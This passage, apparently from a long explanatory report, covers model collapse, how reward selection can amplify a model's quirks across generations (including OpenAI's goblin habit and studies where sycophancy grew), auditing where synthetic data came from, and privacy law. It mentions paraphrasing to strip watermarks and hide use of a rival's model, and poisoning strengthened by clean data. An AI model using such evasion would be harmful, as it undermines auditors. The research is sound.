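The same thing can happen to phrases. If a phrase appears in one of every $n$ outputs, a sample of $n$ outputs has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that copies the sample exactly can't produce it. Marit72's remark that she would "rather squint than sit at home" is the kind of phrase that could be lost this way.

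Chance affects quirks in the same way. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a quirk, and nothing favours or discourages it. Its expected share stays at 1%, but in any single chain of models that each exactly match a sample of the previous model's outputs, the quirk eventually appears in every output or in none. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised case, an outcome's chance of taking over equals its original share, so the quirk would take over in 1% of chains and vanish in the other 99%. With large samples, either could take a very long time.

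Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it predict the next 64 tokens of every passage, and trained the next model on those predictions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28 on the original test articles. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

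### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the old data with new synthetic data each round and adding the synthetic data to everything already collected. The experiments used language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Errors on test stories rose from round to round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

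The accumulated collection was also larger, so a control experiment increased the purely synthetic data at the same rate. Models in the control still got worse, though more slowly.

A simplified mathematical version, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous one's output, shows why. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulates, the new error in round $i$ affects only a fraction $1/i$ of the collection, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. The total can't exceed

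$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the error from a single round.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used in the experiment, so even the "real" data was synthetic. A fixed starting collection protected the models even though people hadn't written it. This matters for alignment because such a collection would presumably also preserve its authors' quirks.

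Accumulation also loses some details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image model trained on faces, the later models still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories.

A later theoretical paper, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), makes the reply to Shumailov and colleagues more precise. It returns to the bell curve, but keeps all earlier data and adds a new batch each round whose real and synthetic values can't be told apart. Even if every new value is synthetic, the expected variance never falls below $1-2/n$ of the original, where $n$ is the number of real values at the start. For $n=100$, that minimum is 98%, compared with 61% after 50 rounds in which new data replaces the old.

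If any fixed share of each batch is real, however small, the curve eventually converges to the true one, but convergence can be slow. With equal batches and a real share $h$ below one half, the squared error in the mean falls roughly as $t^{-2h}$. If a tenth of the new data is real, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many if all of it is real. Turgeman and Tirer see this as a reason to keep working on ways to detect synthetic text.

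Collapse can also be avoided without keeping old data. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the bell curve keeps some variance if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. To do the same, a lab would need more synthetic text each round.

These results make total collapse look unlikely for a lab that keeps its old data. But they mostly assume that each new model trains on a random sample of the previous model's output, and labs rarely sample at random. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and cites work in which biased selection of samples sped up collapse.

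### How selection makes a quirk spread

Labs score a model's answers and keep the good ones as training data. If a quirk makes an answer slightly more likely to be kept, the quirk can spread even when nobody wants it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen.

Let $p$ be the share of outputs with the quirk. Selection favours these outputs by a factor $w$, so an output with the quirk is $w$ times as likely to enter the training data as one without it. If the next model copies that data exactly, its share $p'$ satisfies

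$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the quirk by $w$. With $w=1.5$, a quirk in 1% of outputs reaches about 37% after ten rounds, because its odds grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If a generator adds a line of advice to one in ten rewritten forum posts, and selection favours the line by the same factor of 1.5 per round, the line will appear in more than half of the posts after six rounds.

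A factor of 1.5 doesn't require raters to love the quirk. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and the quirk adds $\Delta$ to an answer's score, the ideal result of training multiplies the quirk's odds by

$$w=e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

so an advantage of about $0.41\beta$ is enough. The growth compounds if each round starts from the latest model. If every round starts again from the original model with the same scores, the odds rise once and then stop.

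Human text works against this growth. Suppose a share $h$ of each round's training data is human text without the quirk. The next model's share is then

$$p'=(1-h)\,\frac{wp}{1+(w-1)p}$$

When the quirk is rare, this is roughly $(1-h)wp$. The quirk shrinks if $(1-h)w$ is less than 1, and more generally it dies out if

$$h\ge 1-\frac{1}{w}$$

For $w=1.5$, one third of the data must be human. Stronger selection requires more, and at $w=3$ the threshold is two thirds.

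Below the threshold, human text still limits the quirk. With $w=1.5$ and $h=0.2$, the quirk settles at 40%. At that level, selection raises its share of the synthetic text to 50%, and a training mix that is one fifth human text brings it back to 40%. Human text also makes the quirk grow much more slowly. Starting from 1%, it reaches only about 5% after ten rounds, compared with 37% without human text.

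The model leaves out a lot. Raters may tire of a joke once every answer contains it, which would lower $w$, and some people may write with the quirk themselves. A lab that notices an unwanted quirk can also select against it. At $w=0.5$, a quirk in 40% of outputs falls to about 2% in five rounds, even with no human text in the training data.

Selection can therefore either improve a model or make it worse. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites a proof that retraining on selected outputs moves a model towards human preferences if the selection is reliable. The risk is that selection also rewards other habits by accident.

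### Do traits grow in real models?

The most direct test supports this distinction between copying and selection. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for people. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's output and had another model score the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

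In one setting, each round of fine-tuning started with a fresh copy of the original model and trained it on the previous model's answers to questions about everyday problems. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, a mystical, gushing tone lasted for 20 rounds without getting stronger.

The exceptions didn't replicate reliably. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create the trait, but nearly disappeared by the sixth round when they used 26. They repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random seeds, and the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

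Models trained on free-form documents gave a similar result, with amplification in 12 of 270 trials. In the examples Roe and colleagues highlight, the trait grew when each round used only 30 documents and stayed level or faded with more. This growth looks a lot like chance variation in small samples.

Roe and colleagues got a different result when they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They always labelled the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, as users might if they liked each new version better. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when every round continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't grow when every round restarted from the original model. The selection model predicts the same difference.

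When a quirk grew, it usually damaged the model in other ways. One model reached almost the maximum score for superstitious optimism by answering mostly in lucky emojis, which a lab would notice at once. Models trained with DPO stayed more coherent, though their sentences became very short. Roe and colleagues therefore consider repeated preference training the most worrying case, because a model can become considerably more biased while still seeming to work.

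These experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they don't rule out slower growth in commercial training. Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a political bias grew without an explicit preference when GPT-2, a much older model, trained repeatedly on its own political articles.

Gender bias may be another exception. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on short professional biographies, then had it write new ones for five rounds of further training. In each test, the model read a real person's biography and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The bias score measured how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession.

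Two of the four runs continued training from the latest model, while the others restarted every round from an earlier model. The generator either continued the opening words of real biographies or wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples.

| Run | Bias before synthetic data | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Latest model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
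| Restarted, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

Bias rose in the first round of every run, and in three runs it ended well above its starting level. The changes often followed existing stereotypes. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

Proskurina and colleagues' results show fairly clearly that synthetic biographies can increase bias, but not that every further round increases it more. In both restarted runs, more than half of the increase came in the first round, and the scores moved up and down afterwards. They conclude that bias grows before a model's general performance collapses, but in the run with the largest final bias, accuracy on a broad knowledge test also fell from 42% to 32%.

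### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial example that involves both selection and reuse. OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, but the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

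OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response almost 80 times as high as in all other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This unintentionally gave goblins a $w$ above 1.

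The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Although the reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI describes how reusing the model's answers as training data could then strengthen the habit. Reinforcement learning produces more answers that mention the creatures, some of these answers become fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model mentions the creatures more readily.

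OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

This is good evidence that an accidental reward can create a habit and that the habit can reach a later model's training data. It doesn't show how much of the growth came from reusing the outputs, because OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without them. The reward alone might explain much of the growth.

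OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt for its coding tool. The fix depended on being able to search for a word. A tendency to reassure patients too much could spread in the same way but would be much harder to find, because no single word identifies it.

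### Do different models already sound alike?

Text from several unrelated models could dilute the quirks of any one of them, but less so if the models share habits. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues argue that models often do. They gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model.

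The similarity scores come from comparing the answers' embeddings, and a score near 1 means two answers are almost the same. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our".

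These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one request normally are. Jiang and colleagues give scores for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after the stricter comparison.

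The critics' own experiment also found a lot of repetition. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and the remaining answers included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied, so the models can produce answers that they usually don't.

Neither team asked people to answer the same requests, and perhaps most people would choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that a hivemind exists, but they leave the question open.

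The cause is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar data or that one model's output may have entered another's training data, but they didn't test either explanation. Models that learned from the same human web pages could sound alike without any feedback loop.

### A lab's own loop and the web

Training on a lab's own model output creates a different feedback loop from training on a web that slowly fills with model-written text. The lab can complete many rounds quickly, select strongly for whatever its scoring model rates highly, and use no human text in some datasets. It can also keep old data, test each model and change the reward. *SynthSentry* points out that the usual remedies for model collapse assume a developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels to check it against. A lab crawling the web may lack all three.

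Model output also returns to training data through the web, but more slowly and more mixed with other text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) examined 5.1 million pages and, after correcting for AI detectors' errors, estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained model-written or model-edited text. That share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

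AI-generated text is more common on new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that models wrote or helped write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The Pew Research Center, using a different method, also got 35% for a group of dated pages in a July 2026 crawl.

If the other 76% of pages counted as human text in the selection model, a quirk would die out unless selection favoured it by a factor of more than about 4. This threshold is rough, because pages vary in length and an edited page may still be mostly human text. It also depends on which pages a developer chooses. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most central sites, such as the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central sites, which include small business and personal sites.

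Web data is even less likely to amplify a quirk peculiar to one model, such as one company's goblin habit, because human text and text from other companies' models dilute it. This protection disappears for habits that most models share. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as human ones (0.70 against 0.34) and that their content was more alike. They found no significant evidence that AI text was making writing styles more uniform. People may use AI more for advertising and other cheerful pages, which would explain part of the difference in tone.

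Dolezal and colleagues leave open whether model collapse needs a single line of models or can also happen among many different ones. They expect changes to the web to affect pre-training more than the later stages, because developers mostly create new data for those stages. But the feedback loop of a lab's models training on its earlier models' output is strongest in that newly created data.

Labs also deliberately add far more synthetic text to some training sets than they would pick up by accident. About half of the text in the first phase of training Soofi S, the German-English model, was synthetic. If the other half were entirely human-written, then under the selection model a quirk would spread if selection favoured it by a factor of more than 2. But much of the synthetic text is rewritten web pages, so it still contains a lot of human content.

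Human text doesn't protect a model against every problem. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that mixing clean data into deliberately poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect.

For ordinary quirks, the human share matters most in the kind of text where the quirk appears. A model may learn from trillions of human-written words and still see no recent, real conversations between a worried patient and a chatbot. Privacy law gives labs the strongest reason to remove those conversations. If a lab replaces all of them with synthetic ones, $h$ is zero for medical advice, even if it is high for the training data overall. A scoring model that slightly prefers reassuring answers could then make each new assistant more reassuring than the last, unless the lab finds a lawful way to keep some real conversations or has people check the results.

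## Can auditors trace where synthetic data came from?

An auditor who can read a lab's records can usually trace synthetic data to the model that generated it, but rarely to all the data that model was trained on. The auditor can't trace the data past the first model whose developer keeps its training data secret, as most leading developers do. Outsiders rely mainly on the training data summaries that EU law now requires and on statistical tests that work only under certain conditions.

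### What a lab can record

A lab that generates its own text controls the process, so for each document it can store the prompt, the exact version of the generator, any real text in the prompt, and every filter or rewrite that followed. Nobody can do this for text collected from the web, because a crawler records a page's address and the date but not whether the page's author used a chatbot.

These records are most useful when something goes wrong. If a generator turns out to reassure patients too much, a lab with a good log can remove every document that generator wrote, without searching for telltale words. If a regulator ordered a lab to delete an unlawfully trained generator, the log would also show which student models were trained on its output.

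An auditor has to trust that the log is genuine. When training starts, the lab can publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The auditor can then check that nobody has edited the log since, but not that it was complete when the hash was published.

Good records can also conflict with privacy. If a lab's log links each rewritten forum post to the original, the lab can trace marit72's rewritten post back to her, which makes it harder to argue that the rewrite is anonymous. Deleting the links would protect her, but then neither she nor an auditor could find out what happened to her post. Text that a model writes without a real document in the prompt doesn't have this problem.

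### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is open source. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 for models released before that date. Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

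The form has a section on synthetic data that the developer created or had someone else create. It covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, including model-written ratings. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data, and link to that model's summary if there is one. For other generators, such as its own unreleased models, the developer provides "information", including a general description of their training data if the developer knows it and people need it to exercise their rights.

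An auditor could follow the links from one model to the next if every developer answered fully, but the form allows developers to report a lot of synthetic data without naming the model that generated it. A developer that downloads a ready-made public dataset reports it as a public dataset, even if a model wrote all of it, and that section has no question about what generated the text. The developer has to name the dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. The exercises that EngGPT2 and Soofi S took from NVIDIA belong in this section. NVIDIA had disclosed which models wrote them, but the form doesn't require developers to pass that information on.

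The form also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as adding descriptions to images. A lab that has a model strip private details from forum posts might argue that this is only cleaning. That's plausible if the model just deletes a name, but much less so if it rewrites the whole post, because the student then trains directly on another model's words. This matters for alignment because Tang and Yen found that the choice of rewriter can change how careful a student is about harm.

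Developers also don't have to report on the form how much text each generator produced. They give the total amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Auditors therefore can't tell from the form whether a named generator produced ten documents or half the dataset.

The European Commission accepted these limits partly to protect trade secrets. It designed the summaries mainly to help copyright holders and people whose data a developer used, but it also hopes researchers will use them to study risks. Privacy regulators want more detail about scraped data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the EDPB's draft guidelines call for as complete a list of sources as possible and an explanation of any types left out. A lab that replaces scraped posts with synthetic ones therefore has less to disclose about where its text came from.

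Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to check the summaries, demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also see more than the public can, because the AI Act separately requires most developers to keep technical documentation, including on where their data came from, and to give it to the office on request. The office is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin.

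California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less disclosure and doesn't make developers name the generator of their synthetic data. The law's text, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, defines synthetic data generation as a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data". A developer that prompts a model for invented posts without giving it any examples might argue that it used no seed data.

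The first disclosures were brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings as broad and general. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston suspects from the headings and bullet points that Claude wrote Anthropic's filing. Style alone can't prove that, and the lack of detail is a bigger problem than who wrote the filing.

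### What the published summaries reveal about generators

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four EU summaries of training content, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and lists 46 more models that it thinks should have one.

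NVIDIA's August 2026 summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models includes an unusually long list of the models that generated its synthetic data. It names more than 60 models from other developers, including many versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, and another 11 unreleased "teacher" models of NVIDIA's own for subjects such as coding, chat and safety. But the summary covers the whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family, so a reader can't tell which generators wrote data for which model.

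The same summary's list of public datasets includes WildChat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Unless NVIDIA kept only the users' messages, Nemotron also trained on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT isn't among the listed generators, and it doesn't have to be, because WildChat is a public dataset.

Other companies mostly name their own models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as examples and mentions unnamed specialised internal and third-party models. GPT-5.6 comes in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, but the AI Accountability Lab has found a summary only for Luna. Mistral AI (2026) names Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 for its small model Ministral 3 8B.

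Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and lists "the externally available Gemini 3 family" as the generator of its synthetic data. Anyone who looks up that generator's training data ends up back at the same document. Google also says it "may use" fine-tuned internal models, but not whether it did.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only types of model, such as "large language models", in the part of the form meant for the names of the models that generated the synthetic data. Anthropic adds that some of the data came from its own models that aren't on the market.

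A summary can score high even if an auditor can't trace the data. In Blankvoort and colleagues' method, an evaluator scores up to 242 items at 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights them by importance. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) applies this method and gives OpenAI almost 93% for transparency in the section on synthetic and other data. It also notes that the named generator may not be uniquely identifiable, that the list may be incomplete, and that OpenAI doesn't describe the generators' training data. OpenAI scored well because the form requires little information and OpenAI provided most of it.

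Some developers publish far more than the law requires. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens of text for its Apertus 1.5 model and says the training data is fully transparent and reproducible. An auditor can search the documents themselves, but unknown models may have written some of the web pages among them.

### Why a lab might not name a rival's model

The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict customers from using the companies' output to develop competing models. A lab that trained on a rival's output without permission would admit a breach of contract by naming the rival's model in a public summary. An honest developer can't avoid this admission when filling in the form, and the Commission even lists as a benefit that companies could learn how others have used their models.

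If a lab in that position names the rival, the rival will certainly find out. If it writes "third-party models" instead, it may be fined, but only if the AI Office decides the answer is inadequate. The Office would have trouble proving what the lab left out, because most of the evidence is in the lab's own records.

The published summaries fit this explanation but don't prove it. OpenAI, Google and Mistral may name mostly their own models because those are the ones they mostly use. Trade secrecy is another reason for silence. Mistral AI says it keeps its datasets private to protect its intellectual property. Fear of a rival also can't explain why Anthropic doesn't name even its own models.

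Labs can more easily disclose which models generated their training data when those models have open licences. In the documentation for one of its models, NVIDIA describes using permissively licensed models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write step-by-step reasoning. Most of the generators in its summary are open models. The summary also lists Google's closed Gemini 3, and NVIDIA doesn't explain the terms under which it used that model, though a company can negotiate permission.

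### Tracing one habit through three models

Suppose a small lab has Nemotron 3 Ultra write 10,000 conversations about side effects instead of scraping marit72's epilepsy forum, then fine-tunes the base version of the same model on them. The finished assistant tells patients with double vision that there is nothing to worry about, and an auditor wants to know where it learned to say this.

This part of the trail is about as traceable as synthetic data gets. The lab's log shows that Nemotron wrote the conversations, and NVIDIA has published the model's weights, so the auditor can rerun the same prompts and see whether Nemotron reassures people too much. The auditor can also train a second assistant on conversations from a different generator and compare the two assistants.

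Nemotron's own teachers are harder to investigate. The auditor can test DeepSeek-R1, which is on NVIDIA's list and has public weights. If its answers are also too reassuring, it might be the source, but so might a dozen other models on the list, since models often share tendencies. NVIDIA's unreleased chat teacher is another obvious candidate, and nobody outside the company can test it.

DeepSeek-R1 was built on another model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data. But DeepSeek noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, which V3-Base may have learned from indirectly. DeepSeek couldn't have logged the prompts behind those answers, because other people had posted them online.

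| Step | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| From Nemotron to the assistant | Every prompt, version and filter, if the lab kept a complete log | Little |
| From other models to Nemotron | The names of more than 60 outside models and 11 internal ones | Which of them wrote medical conversations, how many, and how the internal ones behave |
| From OpenAI's models to DeepSeek-R1 | That some of their answers were in the web data | Which models, how many answers, and what they were about |

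NVIDIA could probably fill in much of the middle row from its own records, but the last row may be impossible for anyone to complete. The auditor also can't tell whether V3-Base was trained on marit72's post, so her words may have played a part even though the lab chose not to scrape her forum.

If the lab had used GPT-6 Astra to write the conversations, the auditor could have traced even less of their history. The auditor could have queried Astra through OpenAI's service and read the names of three earlier models, but couldn't have inspected the weights of any of them.

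### Watermarks that survive training

Outsiders can sometimes tell where synthetic data came from without a lab's records. One way is to look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a generator adds to its text. In a common design, a secret key and the words just before each position determine which words in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" at that position. The generator slightly favours green words. A reader won't notice this, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

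If a text has $T$ words, $G$ of them are green, and half of all words would be green by chance, the evidence for a watermark is

$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

A student that learns from watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same words. Suppose 51% of its words are green. Then $z = 0.02\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 words, $z$ is 2, which would happen by chance about once in 44 tests. With 100,000 words it is about 6.3, and the odds of a coincidence are below one in a billion. (Repeated phrases count only once, because they aren't independent evidence.)

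Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that training on watermarked text leaves detectable traces in real models. With access to the student model's weights, they detected training on watermarked instructions with a false-positive chance below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

The test fails if the generator had no watermark, and an outsider can't run it without the key. In its guidance on the AI Act, OpenAI lists watermarks for images and audio but doesn't mention text. The signal also weakens each time a new model is trained on the previous model's output. If a second student learned from the first and used green words 50.1% of the time, the auditor would need a hundred times as much text for the same confidence.

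Rewriting is a more serious weakness. Pan, Liu and colleagues found that paraphrasing watermarked text before training can remove the watermark that a student model would otherwise inherit (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025). A lab could do this deliberately to hide its use of a rival's model, or accidentally when rewriting text for privacy. Rewriting didn't remove the attitudes to harm in Tang and Yen's experiments, so a student might still inherit a generator's tendency after rewriting has removed the evidence of its source.

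### Testing whether two models are related

An auditor who has the weights of two models can fairly easily tell whether both were trained from the same starting weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified every related pair. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights too little to hide a common origin. A developer could disguise that origin by rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so the paper also presents a test that works despite such rearrangement.

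Leading labs don't publish their weights, but an auditor may not need both models' weights to tell whether one descends from the other. Models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If an unknown model has memorized documents better the later they appeared in another model's training, it probably descends from that model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern by coincidence was at most about 1 in 100 million. But the auditor needs to know the order of the original training data, which developers of closed models don't reveal.

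Both tests detect shared weights. They would find no connection between a Qwen generator and a student based on IBM's Granite, even though Tang and Yen's Granite students picked up some of Qwen's attitude to harm. To detect that kind of connection, an auditor has to compare the models' writing. The classifier in the preference leakage experiments was good at this, but it only had to choose among three students. In a real audit, the true generator might not be among the candidates, and this kind of classifier would still pick one of them.

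### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference can test whether a student trained on a particular synthetic document. The usual attack checks whether the model finds the document unusually predictable. (The leakage attacks described earlier worked in the other direction, from synthetic text back to the real records behind it.)

Membership inference attacks test whether a model was trained on a particular document. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that for large pre-training datasets, these attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. Detection is difficult because a large model typically sees each document only once or a few times, and because other documents closely resemble it. Synthetic text makes the second problem worse, since one generator may write thousands of similar posts.

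Weak evidence adds up over many documents. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average score of training documents is then about 0.18 standard deviations higher than that of other documents. Comparing $n$ suspected documents with $n$ similar ones that the model has never seen gives

$$z\approx 0.18\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With 1,000 of each, $z$ is about 4, and a value that high would occur by chance roughly once in 30,000 tests. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate version of this idea in *LLM Dataset Inference* and correctly detected which parts of a large dataset a model had trained on, with no false alarms.

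The comparison documents must be the same kind of text as the suspected ones. If the suspected posts are from 2024 and the others from 2026, the model may predict the older ones better just because its training data covered their topics. Matching is easier with synthetic data, because an auditor who knows the prompts and has access to the generator can produce fresh documents of the same kind, unless the company has already retired the generator.

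### What an alignment auditor needs to know

A summary of the training data's content helps an auditor look for problems a reader could notice, such as insults or political opinions. To predict which traits a model might pick up that a reader couldn't see in the data, the auditor needs to know which model generated the data and what base model that generator was built from. This is because subliminal learning is strongest when the generator and the model trained on its output share a base model. On the EU form, labs must state which existing model a released model was built from, but they don't have to state this for an unreleased generator.

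A lab's unreleased models are the generators most likely to share a base model with the student. The names of NVIDIA's internal teachers suggest they are versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA describes the data it trained them on, but not the model each one started from. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model, so hidden transfer from GPT-5.5 may be fairly weak. But the unnamed internal models that also wrote training data could be early versions of Astra, which would make the risk much higher.

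Even the generator's correct name may be too vague. A developer could have described the data from either of Tang and Yen's two Qwen3-32B generators in the same words, yet the two datasets had very different effects on student models' attitudes to harm. To predict that difference, an auditor would have to know which version of Qwen3-32B wrote the answers and how its developers had changed it.

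## Can a lab obey privacy law and still train on what people write?

A lab can obey privacy law and still train on what people write if it takes most of its privacy measures before training starts. It can mask personal details, limit what the model learns from any one text (differential privacy), use text that people have licensed or given away, or train on its users' chats under terms they can refuse. These methods keep human writing in the data, so the model picks up fewer traits from whatever model generates synthetic text. But masking leaves some people identifiable, differential privacy makes models much weaker, and licensed text is scarce. After training, a lab still has no reliable way to remove one person's data except by retraining.

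### Masking personal details

The cheapest method is to search the text for personal details and replace them with placeholders. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests this as a possible safeguard for scraped data. The search can miss personal details or flag harmless text.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) measured how often the personal details that detectors flag are real. The researchers ran two sets of detectors over the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and checked a sample of 1,750 detections by hand. With the better set, about 77% of the detected email addresses were real, as were 57% of the IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and 22% of the phone numbers. Almost all of the other set's phone number detections were wrong.

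If a lab masked everything the better set flagged as a phone number, it would remove about 280,000 phone numbers from the Pile and a million strings that only looked like them. That would hardly hurt a chatbot, but it might hurt a model that needs to read laboratory results or part numbers.

The hand check didn't count the details that were missed, which matter more for privacy. In Google DeepMind's test with planted details, a commercial detector missed nearly half of them and a rewriting model missed 1%. Such detectors would also find nothing to mask in marit72's post.

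A few personal details left in the training data by mistake can leak later in training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses a model could reproduce as training went on. Sometimes the model couldn't reproduce an address right after training on it, but could after later training on other people's details. Late in training, this delayed memorisation was about three times as common as the immediate kind. A lab that tests for leaks only once, halfway through training, could therefore miss some.

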